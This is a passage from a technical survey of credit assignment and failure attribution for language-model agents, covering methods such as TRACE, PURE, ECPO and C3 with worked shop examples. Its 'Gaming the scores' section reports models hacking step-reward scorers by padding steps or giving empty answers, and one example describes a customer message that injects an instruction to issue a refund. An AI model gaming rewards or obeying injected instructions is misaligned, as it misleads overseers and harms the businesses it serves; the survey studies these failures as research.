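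A critic that is given the answer will sometimes reward a lucky guess. Suppose the shop's owner wants a discount function and hasn't said whether the discount is a percentage or a fixed amount. The agent asks half the time, which always leads to success, and otherwise guesses at random. The critic values the situation at 0.75 and gives +0.25 for asking, +0.25 for a right guess and −0.75 for a wrong one. Over many owners, guessing averages −0.25, which is the correct advantage. The luck cancels out in training because the agent's choices can't depend on an answer it doesn't have. But a developer reading the scores for one conversation would see a lucky guess rated as highly as asking.

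### Credit from a more predictable answer

In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research and the University of Wisconsin–Madison used the correct answer to score steps without training a critic. They worked on search agents, which call tools to search for pages, open them and find text within them. After each tool call, they gave a frozen copy of the original model the record so far and calculated how likely it was to write the correct answer next. A call that turns up good evidence should raise that probability.

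Let $S_k$ be the record after $k$ calls and $y^*$ the correct answer, which is $m$ tokens long. If $P(y^* \mid S_k)$ is the probability that the frozen model would write the whole answer after reading the record, the average log-probability per token is

$$\bar{\ell}_k = \frac{\log P(y^* \mid S_k)}{m}.$$

This is zero if the model is certain of the answer and negative otherwise. The remaining gap is $d_k = -\bar{\ell}_k + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon = 0.1$ keeps the gap above zero. The credit of call $k$ is the logarithm of the ratio between the gap before it and the gap after it:

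$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_{k-1}}{d_k}.$$

A call that halves the gap receives a reward of $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, whatever the gap's size. Without the ratio, narrowing the gap from 5.1 to 5.0 would receive the same reward as narrowing it from 0.2 to 0.1, although the first barely reduces the remaining uncertainty and the second halves it.

Suppose the shop's owner asks where a supplier makes its mugs, and the correct answer is Porto. The probabilities below are typical per-token values. The last column uses a look-ahead explained later.

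| Tool call | Probability of the answer afterwards | Gap afterwards | Credit | Credit with look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 2% | 4.0 | | |
| Search for the supplier | 15% | 2.0 | +0.69 | +0.23 |
| Repeat the same search | 15% | 2.0 | 0 | +0.35 |
| Open another company's page | 9% | 2.5 | −0.22 | +0.59 |
| Open the supplier's page | 67% | 0.5 | +1.61 | +1.61 |

The credits in the fourth column add up to 2.08, which is $\log(4.0/0.5)$. Each intermediate gap appears once as a numerator and once as a denominator, so it cancels:

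$$\sum_{k=1}^{T} \delta_k = \log\frac{d_0}{d_1} + \log\frac{d_1}{d_2} + \dots + \log\frac{d_{T-1}}{d_T} = \log\frac{d_0}{d_T}.$$

The total depends only on the first and last gaps. The agent can't raise it by repeating searches, and if it wanders off and comes back, the loss and the gain cancel.

One-step credit often undervalues searches, because a search may return only links, and the answer becomes predictable when the agent opens one. Tao and colleagues therefore give each call a weighted average of its own credit and those of the next two calls, with weights 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This makes the telescoping inexact. In the example, the useless repeated search gets +0.35, more than the useful first search, because it came closer to the call that opened the page with the answer. The last three calls also receive part of the outcome score. Training adds 0.2 times the resulting turn credit to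 the usual GRPO score, so the final result still has the most influence.

The table gives accuracy in percent on BrowseComp-Plus, the set of search-heavy questions that Self-Credit also used. All the trained agents had the same data, tools and outcome reward.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, outcome only | GSPO, outcome only | GiGPO | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 7.2 | 30.0 | 29.7 | 27.7 | 35.6 |
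| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 8.4 | 36.4 | 39.7 | 33.0 | 42.6 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained models came from outcome rewards alone. TRACE scored 5.6 points higher than GRPO with the small model and 6.2 points higher with the large one. With the large model, it also beat GSPO, a variant of GRPO that limits updates for whole responses instead of single tokens, by 2.9 points. TRACE also beat GRPO on three benchmarks that use the live web. GiGPO did worse than GRPO, possibly because search agents rarely see the same page of results twice.

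Variations on the small model show which parts mattered:

- Crediting the raw change in log-probability gave 32.4%, against 35.5% for the log-ratio.
- Without the credit from changes in predictability, accuracy was 30.0%. It peaked at 35.6% with a moderate look-ahead and fell to 28.9% with the longest one.
- Too much weight on turn credit reduced accuracy to 31.1%.
- Replacing the frozen original model with a partly trained one gave 36.1%, so the method doesn't seem to need a strong scorer.

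Each figure comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or two could be noise.

TRACE needs a known answer, preferably a short one. Tao and colleagues doubt that the method would carry over directly to a software patch across several files, where many patches may be right, or to a request with no single correct response. The shop has no correct answer whose probability a model could track over the quarter. Predictability is also only a proxy for progress. A page that mentions Porto for an unrelated reason might make the answer more predictable without providing evidence for it.

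### Gaming the scores

An agent trained on step scores learns to produce steps that score well, but those steps may not help. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes three ways this happened with mathematics problems. Some models failed the problem but got full marks by appending another problem that was already solved. Others split their work into more and more steps to raise the average score, or put everything into a single step. In the most extreme case reported in *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026), models trained only on step scores scored above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems.

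Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace much of the problem to adding the scores up. Reinforcement learning normally values a step by the sum of the rewards that follow, so a long series of easy, high-scoring steps can outweigh a fatal mistake. Their method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step instead. Suppose a scorer rates two solutions as follows:

| Solution | Step scores | Sum | Worst step |
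|---|---|---|---|
| Plans at length, then makes an error | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.8 | 0.7 | −0.8 |
| Solves the problem directly | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

The wrong solution has the higher sum, and ten more planning steps would raise it to 5.7. Scoring each solution by its worst step instead ranks the correct one higher, and adding planning steps can't change that.

If $r_t$ is the score of step $t$ and $w$ is the worst of the $n$ steps, the return from step $t$ is

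$$G_t = \begin{cases} \min(r_t, \dots, r_n) & \text{if } t \le w, \\ 0 & \text{if } t > w. \end{cases}$$

Every step up to the worst one shares its score, and later steps get nothing. In practice PURE multiplies each score by a weight before adding the scores in the usual way:

$$r_i^{*} = \frac{\exp(-r_i/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(-r_j/T)}\; r_i .$$

At temperature $T = 0.1$, the lowest score gets almost all of the weight. A developer doesn't have to change the rest of the training code.

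Cheng and colleagues trained a scorer on PRM800K and used it to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 average accuracy on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30%, below the untrained model's 39.5%. The model had learned to plan without solving the problems. With the worst-step rule, average accuracy reached 49.3%, slightly above the 48.3% from training on verified answers, and on one benchmark the model reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps.

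The gaming still returned around training step 270, when the model began to answer problems with "Thank you" or with nothing. The scorer's rating of a step doesn't depend on whether anything follows it, so a harmless opening gets a good score even if it is the whole response. In the table above, a response that stopped after one planning step would have a worst score of 0.5, higher than either solution's. Adding verified answers for a tenth of the problems prevented this and raised average accuracy to 53.3%.

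Training with that mixture also collapsed, at step 365, when Cheng and colleagues used another model and doubled the weight of the step scores. The model had learned to produce long, repetitive responses that the answer checker marked as correct, and about five updates were enough to ruin the policy.

The worst-step rule suits mathematics, where one wrong step usually ruins a solution, and agent tasks in which any serious mistake causes failure. It fits the shop less well, since profit is closer to a sum of many contributions. Under this rule, a quarter with excellent purchasing and one rude email would receive the email's score.

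### Checking step scores against reruns

A higher success rate after training doesn't show that step scores identify the steps that mattered. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Haiyue Zhang, 2026) tested whether they do by rerunning turns in ALFWorld, a household text game, and comparing the scores with the measured effects of actions.

The audit selected 43 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter agent and four turns from each, 172 turns in all. At every turn, the simulator restored the earlier state and the agent continued from five different actions, the original one and four alternatives. The measured credit was

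$$A_t = p_t(\text{original action}) - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_t(\text{alternative } k),$$

where $p_t$ is the share of continuations that succeeded. Each action got 16 continuations in one set of runs and another 16 in an independent set, which makes $172 \times 5 \times 16 \times 2 = 27{,}520$ continuations.

The first question was whether the reruns agreed with themselves. The Pearson correlation between the two sets, which measures how well a straight line relates the sizes of the effects, was 0.736. The Spearman correlation, which compares only their order, was 0.330. A perfect match would give 1 on both measures. The two can differ widely when a few effects are large and the rest are close to zero, as in this invented example:

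| Turn | Effect in first set (points) | Effect in second set (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +60 | +55 |
| 2 | +3 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | +3 |
| 4 | −3 | +1 |
| 5 | +2 | −3 |

The Pearson correlation here is 0.99 because the one large effect appears in both sets, but the Spearman correlation is only 0.2 because the order of the other four turns is noise. Something similar probably happened in the audit. When the first set grew from one continuation per action to 16, the Pearson correlation rose from 0.236 to 0.736, while the Spearman correlation rose only from 0.236 to 0.330.

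Reruns may still be able to rank steps despite the low Spearman figure, which has an uncertainty interval of 0.134 to 0.517 and pools turns from different attempts. Within a single attempt, where a developer would look for the decisive step, the two sets ordered 103 of the 150 untied pairs the same way. The median within-attempt Spearman correlation was 0.600, although ties left it undefined for 14 of the 43 attempts.

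Only 3 of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. The other 169 turns may still have mattered, because the typical uncertainty interval was 59 points wide, so an action that raised the chance of success by 20 points could easily have gone undetected. Even 80 continuations per turn were usually too few to tell whether an action helped or hurt, so an exact answer would take a lot of computation.

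Haiyue Zhang then compared step scores with measured effects from an earlier set of reruns. A 72-billion-parameter judge rated each turn −1, 0 or 1, and its ratings had a median rank correlation of 0.114 with the measured effects, which is weak but unlikely to be due to chance. For scores based on HCAPO, the hindsight method that rates an action by how well it fits a known successful ending, the correlation was 0.019, which can't be distinguished from zero. With the deeper reruns, the medians were 0.775 for the judge and 0.200 for the HCAPO-based scores, but because of ties, Zhang could calculate correlations for only 13 and 23 attempts respectively.

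A further test examined whether scores help rescue a failed attempt. For each of 30 failures, a score was used to select one of the four turns. The alternative action at that turn that succeeded most often in the first set of reruns was then evaluated in the second set. With the HCAPO-style score, the new action succeeded 8.54 percentage points more often than repeating the original action. Selecting the turn where the agent was least confident gave the same gain, but the two rules chose the same turn in 23 of the 30 cases.

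The 8.54 points reflect both the choice of turn and the choice of action, but the score was used only to choose the turn. To isolate the effect of that choice, the audit also picked turns at random and chose actions by the same rule. Turns chosen by score did 3.33 points better than random ones, with an interval from −2.1 to +13.3. Turns chosen by the judge did 3.54 points better, with an interval from 0 to 9.0. The scores may therefore be useless for choosing where to intervene, or they may help considerably and 30 failures are too few to show it. The audit also covers only one model and one game.

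### Why poorly ranked scores can still train an agent

Training mostly depends on comparing actions in the same situation, while ranking steps means comparing actions across different situations. Suppose the correct scores at turn 5 are +0.3 for phoning a customer and −0.3 for emailing, and at turn 9 they are +0.1 for offering a discount and −0.1 for not offering one. If a faulty scorer adds 1 to both scores at turn 9, it ranks either choice there above phoning the customer, which is badly wrong as a diagnosis. But the added 1 acts as a baseline that doesn't depend on the action, so the average training update stays the same. Haiyue Zhang makes this point in general terms.

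Averaging over many updates also helps, as it does with whole-attempt scores, as long as the scorer's errors don't consistently favor the same bad action. Methods such as TRACE also keep the outcome reward, which can correct some of the remaining errors.

The audit included a small training test in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for six updates, either with or without hindsight information in its step scores. The version with hindsight solved two more of the 128 test tasks than the version without it after three updates, and two fewer after six. Only 7 of its 96 training groups contained both successes and failures, so the test could hardly have detected a benefit.

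### When denser credit helps

Step scores can also hurt training when they are based on too few attempts. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in GiGPO, which compares actions that different attempts took in the same state. Suppose eight attempts reach the same room. Seven take action A, and six of those succeed. The eighth takes action B and succeeds. Before any discount for delay, GiGPO gives B a step credit of +0.38 and A an average of −0.05, so training pushes the agent toward B because of a single success.

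This becomes more common as an agent improves, because it settles on one action and tries the others only occasionally. The share of states with such lopsided evidence rose from 9% to 28% during training. Li and colleagues' method, ECPO, first pulls each action's average return $\bar{G}_u$ toward the average for the state, $\mu$:

$$\tilde{\mu}_u = \frac{n_u \bar{G}_u + \kappa\mu}{n_u + \kappa},$$

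where $n_u$ is the number of attempts that took action $u$ and $\kappa = 2$. In the example, B's estimate falls from 100% to 91.7%, and A's rises slightly from 85.7% to 86.1%. ECPO then standardizes the difference between the estimates, which makes it large again. What protects the agent here is a second step, which multiplies the credit by roughly the share of the variation in results that the choice of action explains. That share is only 2% in the example, so B's final credit is about +0.03.

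With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues raised GiGPO's success rate from 87.5% to 92.7% on ALFWorld and from 64.6% to 71.9% on WebShop. Either step alone gave a success rate of just under 90% on ALFWorld. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains were only 1.1 and 2.3 points. More attempts per task also helped, but GiGPO remained behind ECPO with four, eight or ten attempts.

Chenyu Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage, Not Targeting*, question whether singling out important turns helps. They studied customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, where a program checks the shop's database at the end. An agent has to look up the customer, the order and the replacement product before it can make an exchange. Successful attempts needed five to eight such calls, but usually only the last one changed the database. In 98% of attempts, a score based on visible progress would therefore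 give all the credit to one turn.

They collected one batch of attempts and trained several copies of a 14-billion-parameter model on it, each with a different way of dividing credit. The scores below, from 0 to 1, measure how well the final states of new tasks met the checker's conditions.

| Training signal | Result |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.522 |
| Pass or fail, same credit for every turn | 0.484 |
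| Partial progress, same credit for every turn | 0.563 |
| Partial progress, credit on the turns that changed the database | 0.510 |
| Partial progress, credit on random turns | 0.513 |

Concentrating credit on the turns that showed progress worked no better than concentrating it on random turns, and both did worse than crediting every turn equally. Chenyu Zhou and colleagues argue that the harm came from leaving out the earlier lookups, which the agent needed to make the exchange. The pattern recurred on BFCL, a tool-use benchmark whose checker runs after every turn. Compared with equal credit, crediting the steps visible to the checker lowered the success rate by 3.6 points, and crediting random turns lowered it by 3.4 points.

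Another experiment, with a different model, varied how widely a fixed total of credit was spread. Compared with spreading it over every turn, putting it all on one turn lowered success by 4.8 points, and spreading it over the steps visible to the checker lowered success by 1.7 points. Spreading it over all tool calls made no clear difference. In a simulation where the true chain of necessary steps was known, targeted credit beat equal credit only when the checker could verify about four-fifths of that chain. On the τ²-bench tasks, the checker could verify 12% to 20% of the chain.

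These comparisons cover only the first training update, because after that each copy of the model would collect different data. They can't show which method would perform best after hundreds of updates. In particular, the pass-or-fail result doesn't show that outcome rewards work poorly over a full training run, where the same kind of reward took TRACE's small model from 7.2% to 30.0%.

TRACE's gains are compatible with this finding. A database check misses early steps such as looking up an order, because they leave the database unchanged. TRACE can credit early steps because a search can make an answer more predictable. It also adds its credit for each turn to an outcome score for the whole attempt.

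Chenyu Zhou and colleagues recommend shuffling credit among turns as a standard check on any method meant to identify the important turns. GACA passed a similar check on ALFWorld, where shuffling its weights lowered the success rate. However, most turns there also kept part of the score for the whole attempt.

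## Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Failure attribution is the task of identifying the agent and the step that caused a failed run. Errors in step credit can average out during training, but they remain a problem for an engineer who has one failed run and wants to know what to fix. Researchers test failure attribution mainly on teams of language-model agents, in which one agent might plan, another browse the web and a third write code.

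### The decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, gave the task its usual definition. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let $\tau^{(i,t)}$ be the run we would get by replacing agent $i$'s mistake at step $t$ with a correct action. The mistake is a decisive error if

$$Z(\tau) = 1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)}) = 0 .$$

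When several mistakes meet this condition, Zhang and colleagues choose the earliest. In the earlier example of the mistyped stock order and the unread confirmation email, they would choose the typo. If each mistake alone would have caused the full loss, correcting only one would not reduce the loss. In *DCFA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the definition to such cases by choosing the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

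The answer also depends on what happens after the correction. Zhang and colleagues adjust the later actions "to ensure correctness", which, taken literally, can put the blame on a harmless mistake. Suppose the agent also misspelled the supplier's name in a private note before it placed the order. If we correct the note and make every later action correct, the run succeeds, so the misspelling counts as the earliest decisive error. If we keep the later actions exactly as they were, correcting the note doesn't change the outcome, but in other cases the agent might answer an email that, after the correction, nobody sent. Letting the agent continue by itself avoids both problems, but it may succeed in some reruns and fail in others, so the definition would need a probability instead of a yes or no.

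### The Who&When benchmark

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from 184 failed runs by 127 agent systems. An algorithm assembled the agent teams for 126 of the runs, which last at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and last up to 130 steps. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run.

The researchers then had OpenAI's GPT-4o try to find the same agents and steps in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found an error, or repeatedly halved the log to narrow down where the error was. Reading the whole log worked best for agents, naming the right one 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guesses. The best method for steps was reading one at a time, but it found the right step only 14.2% of the time, and random guesses would have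 scored about 12%. On logs of more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

When their results were pooled across the Magentic-One logs, all three methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error. A developer could therefore use them to choose which agent to improve first, even though they were unreliable on any single run.

### Results from late 2026

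Step accuracy has risen a great deal since then. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that found the right step in 50.0% of the short logs and 32.8% of the long ones, still with GPT-4o. The model traces how information passed from step to step and marks where a wrong claim entered and where it spread. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidate steps, and the model judges which correction would have rescued the run. That judgment is a guess, since nobody reruns the agents to test it.

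*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) also checks how each agent used the information it received. In one example, a program correctly finds that, of the US presidents' birthplaces, Braintree and Honolulu are farthest apart, but the next agent reports Honolulu and Quincy. A map of the information flow shows only that the second step relied on the first. BLADE reveals the misreading by checking whether the second agent used its source faithfully. Across four sets of logs, the map alone gave mixed results, and adding these checks raised step accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points.

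Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tried newer models with ordinary prompts. The table gives step accuracy in percent on Who&When:

| Method | Model | Correct answer supplied | Short logs | Long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once, 2025 | GPT-4o | No | 13.5 | 3.5 |
| EMFA | GPT-4o | No | 50.0 | 32.8 |
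| Whole log at once | Jev | No | 50.0 | 24.1 |
| BLADE | Jev | No | 54.0 | 31.0 |
| Ordinary prompt | GPT-5.6 Terra | No | 52.4 | 35.7 |
| Ordinary prompt | Claude Opus 4.8 | No | 46.0 | 39.3 |
| DCFA | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | 53.2 | 22.4 |

Only comparisons between rows with the same model show what a method adds. Jev is a model that returns probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Given the whole log, it reached 50.0% step accuracy on short logs, and BLADE added four points. The newest general models do about as well with an ordinary prompt as older ones do with an elaborate method. However, Zheng and colleagues tested them on only part of the benchmark. Their percentages imply 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so one long log changes the accuracy on long logs by 3.6 points. DCFA's results aren't directly comparable with the others because it uses the correct answer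 to the original task, which the owner of a real system often doesn't have.

EMFA's gain may also depend on using GPT-4o. With three newer open models, Liao and colleagues found only about 40% of the steps in short logs, ten percentage points fewer than with GPT-4o. The method relies on detailed prompts and rules about who is responsible for what, which may suit GPT-4o particularly well.

Accuracy is much higher when researchers plant the errors. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a set of 12,326 failed runs. Its developers made each one by inserting an error into a successful run, and kept the result only if the run then failed. BLADE found the right step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs in this set, compared with 31.0% of Magentic-One's natural failures. Some of the difference is due to length, because accuracy fell to 56.1% on planted failures with more than seven agent steps. Planted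 errors may also be easier to spot. In 636 of the 811 Magentic-One runs, the agents' own progress record revealed the altered step, so Guo and colleagues removed that record before testing. Planting an error gives firmer evidence of its effect than an annotator's opinion does, but some of the runs still have several acceptable answers, according to *DeFA* (2026).

### Do models know more than they report?

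Zheng and colleagues also examined whether small models lack the information needed to find a failing step or have it but fail to report it. They fed logs to seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded the models' activations at the end of each step. They trained a linear probe, which calculates a weighted sum of these activations, to pick out the step the annotators had labelled. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the probe found the right step in 47.6% of short logs and 28.6% of long ones. With the best prompts, the figures were 14.3% and 7.1%.

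The researchers then tried to get the model to output this information. In a method called grafting, they found attention heads (components that select relevant earlier text) that tended to focus on the failing step. They used the step these heads selected to adjust other heads that shape the answer. This raised the same model's accuracy to 30.2% on short logs and 10.7% on long ones, without further training.

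The gap between probes and prompts probably overstates how much information the models hold about the failure, because only the probes were trained on labelled logs. A probe could learn that annotators tend to blame a certain agent or an early step, which would raise its score on this benchmark even if it picked up nothing about the failure itself. Training another probe on only each step's position and the agent's name would show how much of the original probes' accuracy could come from these patterns.

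The five closed models that Zheng and colleagues tested found 43% to 52% of the steps in short logs, compared with 8% to 22% for the small open models. This gap suggests a consistent benefit from larger or more capable models, although Zheng and colleagues see none.

### Redrawing a step

All of these methods work from a record of the failure. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) instead runs the agent again. In the paper's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to give the refund, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. The tool call issues the refund, but the mistake was the earlier decision to give it.

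To test a step, the software restores everything the agent had received up to that point and draws a new action from the same model. The agent then continues to the end. After repeating this many times, the software compares the share of bad outcomes with the original run. Suppose the agent obeys such a message 30% of the time, and always issues and confirms a refund once it has decided to:

| Step redrawn | Reruns that end in a refund | Apparent effect |
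|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 30% | 70 points |
| Decide to refund | 30% | 70 points |
| Call the refund tool | 100% | 0 |
| Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order had nothing to do with the failure, yet it appears to matter as much as the decision, because redrawing the lookup also redraws every later step, including the decision. Shah therefore uses a point-of-commitment rule, which chooses the latest step whose effect is statistically distinguishable from zero. Here that step is the decision, since redrawing the tool call or any step after it no longer changes the outcome.

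The rule can still pick a minor step if the agent loses its chance of success over several steps. Suppose that chance is 90% before step 1, 20% after it and zero after step 2. Redrawing step 2 leads to success in 20% of reruns, so with enough reruns the rule picks step 2, even though step 1 caused most of the loss. Adding reruns can also move the rule's choice to a later step, because smaller chances of success become detectable. Comparing the chance of success before and after each step avoids this problem, since it attributes a loss of 70 percentage points to step 1 and 20 to step 2.

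Redrawing also misses any mistake the agent always makes. If the agent obeyed every hidden instruction, all reruns would end in a refund and every effect would be zero. A developer would then have to force a different decision or remove the instruction from the message, and Shah's software allows both.

For failures that need two mistakes, the software estimates Shapley values. Shah tested this on an invented three-step process in which the outcome was bad only if two particular steps both went wrong. When redrawn, each of those steps went wrong 30% of the time, so the total effect to divide was $1 - 0.3^2 = 0.91$, or 0.455 for each of the two steps and nothing for the third. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0. Testing one step at a time gave effects that added up to more than 0.91, the same double counting as with the typo and the unread email.

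This confirms that the calculation works on a small process whose causes are known, but not that the method finds the cause of a failure in a long run by a real agent. Shah's demonstrations used mocked tools, which return reproducible results without affecting anything outside the test. The method doesn't cover tools with real side effects, such as one that has already sent money to a customer.

### Are the labels right?

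Human labels of the decisive step are uncertain. The three annotators of Who&When spent 84 hours on 184 logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels, which they settled by discussion. Other groups measured annotators' agreement on the step before any discussion, using scales where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Agreement was 0.64 in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), 0.67 for one set of coding runs in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) and 0.78 in *TrajAudit* (2026), although each used a different formula. Annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* also saw suggestions from models, which may have increased their agreement.

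Annotators can agree on the wrong step. *TrajAudit* tested its labels on a sample of 30 runs by correcting the labelled step and letting the agent continue. If the agent then succeeds, that supports the label, but correcting a different step might have worked just as well.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, checked labels more thoroughly. For 47 failed runs by a 27-billion-parameter coding agent, all on tasks it sometimes solved, they restored the agent's files and conversation at many points in each run and measured how often it then succeeded. The loss at step $t$, $\Delta_t$, is the fall in the chance of success across that step, which is VinePPO's step credit with the sign reversed. The losses add up to the agent's original chance of success, so they divide the failure among the run's steps. This took an average of 331 reruns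 per failed run.

Four OpenAI models read the same runs and named the first mistake. Only 7 of their 162 labels matched the step where the measured chance of success fell most, and at 66% of the labels it didn't fall. A human annotator with a software background also labelled 30 of the runs and named a step in 23 of them. Two of those steps matched the step with the largest fall. The researchers tested ten of the human labels with extra reruns, and at five of them the chance of success didn't fall.

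The greatest loss typically came 28% of the way through a run, often when the agent read a file and drew the wrong conclusion. Edits made up 31% of the models' labels but only 6% of the steps with the greatest loss. A wrong idea becomes visible once the agent writes it into the code, but much of the loss may already have occurred by then.

The labels and the reruns measure different things, so these results don't prove that half or more of the labels are wrong. A label compares the agent's action with a correct one, while $\Delta_t$ compares it with what the same agent usually does at that point. A habitual mistake, such as skipping confirmation emails, therefore shows almost no loss. The measurements are also noisy. With 16 reruns on each side of a step, a real fall from 50% to 40% would appear as no fall about a third of the time.

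The researchers also tested whether a controller could use the labels to decide when to abandon a run and start the task again. Restarting at the best measured point raised the expected success rate from 44% to 57%. But restarting at the step a model labelled lowered it by 3 to 8 points, partly because the two newest models also labelled mistakes in eight of ten successful runs. This is good evidence against using such labels to trigger restarts. It is weaker evidence about their value for debugging, because the researchers didn't correct the labelled step.

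In 30 of the 47 failures, no single step accounted for half of the loss. Shen and colleagues call this erosion, and it undermines any benchmark that requires identifying one exact step. When they simulated repeating their own procedure, it recovered the step of greatest loss only 28% of the time. It could more reliably identify a point after which the agent had almost no chance of success.

Some disagreement also comes from asking annotators different questions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes the origin of a failure, where the run first went off course in a way that led to the failure, from the decisive step, whose correction would have avoided it. An annotator looking for the origin and another looking for the decisive step could name different steps and both be right.

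### Credit within a team

To train a whole team of agents, a developer needs to give each agent credit for successes as well as blame for failures, so identifying the agent that caused a failure isn't enough. A shared reward gives an agent that did nothing useful as much credit as the one that kept the run from failing, just as a single score for a whole attempt gives every action in it the same credit.

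Difference rewards, which *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) traces to work by Wolpert and Tumer in 2001, compare the team's result with the result it would have had without one agent's contribution. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Graph Convolution Communication* (2020) gives a version that replaces agent $n$'s action $a_n$ with a default action $c_n$ and leaves the other agents' actions $\mathbf{a}_{-n}$ unchanged:

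$$D_n = R(s, \mathbf{a}) - R\big(s, (\mathbf{a}_{-n}, c_n)\big).$$

Suppose one agent buys the shop's stock and another handles its adverts. As before, profit is $10,800 if they order 100 mugs and advertise them, $9,600 if they order without advertising, and $10,000 if they order nothing. With "do nothing" as the default, the buyer's difference reward is $800 and the advertiser's is $1,200. These add up to $2,000 although the team gained only $800, so they can't be used to divide the profit. They are still useful for training because the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action, so each agent can raise its reward only by raising the team's profit.

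Every difference reward requires another simulation. *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) introduced a method called COMA, which avoids this by training one critic that sees the actions of the whole team. COMA also replaces the fixed default with the agent's usual mix of actions, so its credit is an advantage:

$$A_n(s,\mathbf{a}) = Q(s,\mathbf{a}) - \sum_{a'} \pi_n(a' \mid o_n)\, Q\big(s,(\mathbf{a}_{-n}, a')\big).$$

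If the buyer orders mugs half the time, its baseline is $10,400 and ordering earns a credit of $400. If the advertiser advertises three times in four, its baseline is $10,500 and its credit is $300. The critic can estimate all of these values at once, but its estimates may be wrong. The sum also covers every possible action, which is feasible for moves in a game but not for all the messages a language model could write.

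*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the prediction with an actual run. Its method, C3, returns to the moment before an agent wrote a message and has the agent write several alternatives. The rest of the team then carries on from each alternative several times. As in *Branching Policy Optimization*, a message's credit is the average reward after it minus the average for the other alternatives.

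Suppose a planning agent writes three plans and the team continues from each one four times, succeeding four times with the first plan, twice with the second and never with the third. Each plan's credit is its success rate minus the average success rate of the other two, which gives +0.75, 0 and −0.75. A simpler approach deletes an agent's message, but this measures the value of having the agent on the team rather than the value of what it wrote. It also leaves later agents with a gap they would rarely face in practice.

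Chen and colleagues call their credit exact, meaning that it has no systematic error and that enough continuations will bring it as close to the true value as desired. This holds if the written record contains everything that affects what happens next, including tool results, memory and the choice of which agent acts. Random events may differ between continuations if they keep the same probabilities as in the original situation, but the guarantee fails if any other relevant fact is missing from the record. A team that only exchanges text about a mathematics problem meets this condition, apart from the rounding differences that arise in any replay, but a team that emails customers doesn't, because the record leaves out things that affect how the customers respond.

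Chen and colleagues tested C3 on two agents, one that planned a solution to a mathematics problem and one that carried it out. Using four continuations of each message, C3 produced a ranking that correlated at 0.69 with the ranking from a separate set of 16 continuations. Rankings from two sets of 16 correlated at 0.73, so C3 had little room to improve. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29.

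Training with these credits also worked better. After training with the same number of runs, the pair solved 82.8% of problems on the MATH500 benchmark with C3, 74.5% with one shared score for the whole run, and 69.3% with a critic. The advantage was smaller when the agents could write longer answers. C3 then raised the average score on four benchmarks by 2.3 points and the critic raised it by 1.2, but this comparison used only one trained model for each method.

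Unbiased credits can still be imprecise. The noise in each one depends on the number of continuations and how much their results vary, but not directly on the size of the team. In a long chain, however, the wording of the first message may make little difference to the final result. When the researchers split the continuations in half and used each half to rank the alternative opening messages, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. By their variance estimates, two independent rankings for the ten-agent team would each need roughly 65 continuations of every alternative to reach a correlation of 0.5.

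## Why the methods break down in open-ended environments

The online shop is an open-ended environment, meaning it has no fixed list of tasks, no way to reset, no clear end and no automatic checker. Most credit assignment methods need at least one of these features, along with other conditions that benchmarks usually provide. The table lists seven such conditions.

| Assumption | Methods that depend on it | What happens in the shop |
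|---|---|---|
| A developer can return to an earlier state | VinePPO, branching, C3, Causal Agent Replay, simulated Shapley values | Customers remember emails, and money stays spent |
| The agent can attempt the same task many times | REINFORCE, GRPO, GiGPO, GraphHCA | Each quarter happens once |
| An attempt has a clear end | Whole-attempt scores, RUDDER, hindsight methods | Contracts and customers outlast the quarter |
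| The world stays the same | Critics, hindsight models, anything trained on old logs | Seasons, suppliers and rivals change |
| The record is complete | Critics, state matching, hindsight ratios | The agent never sees a rival's plans |
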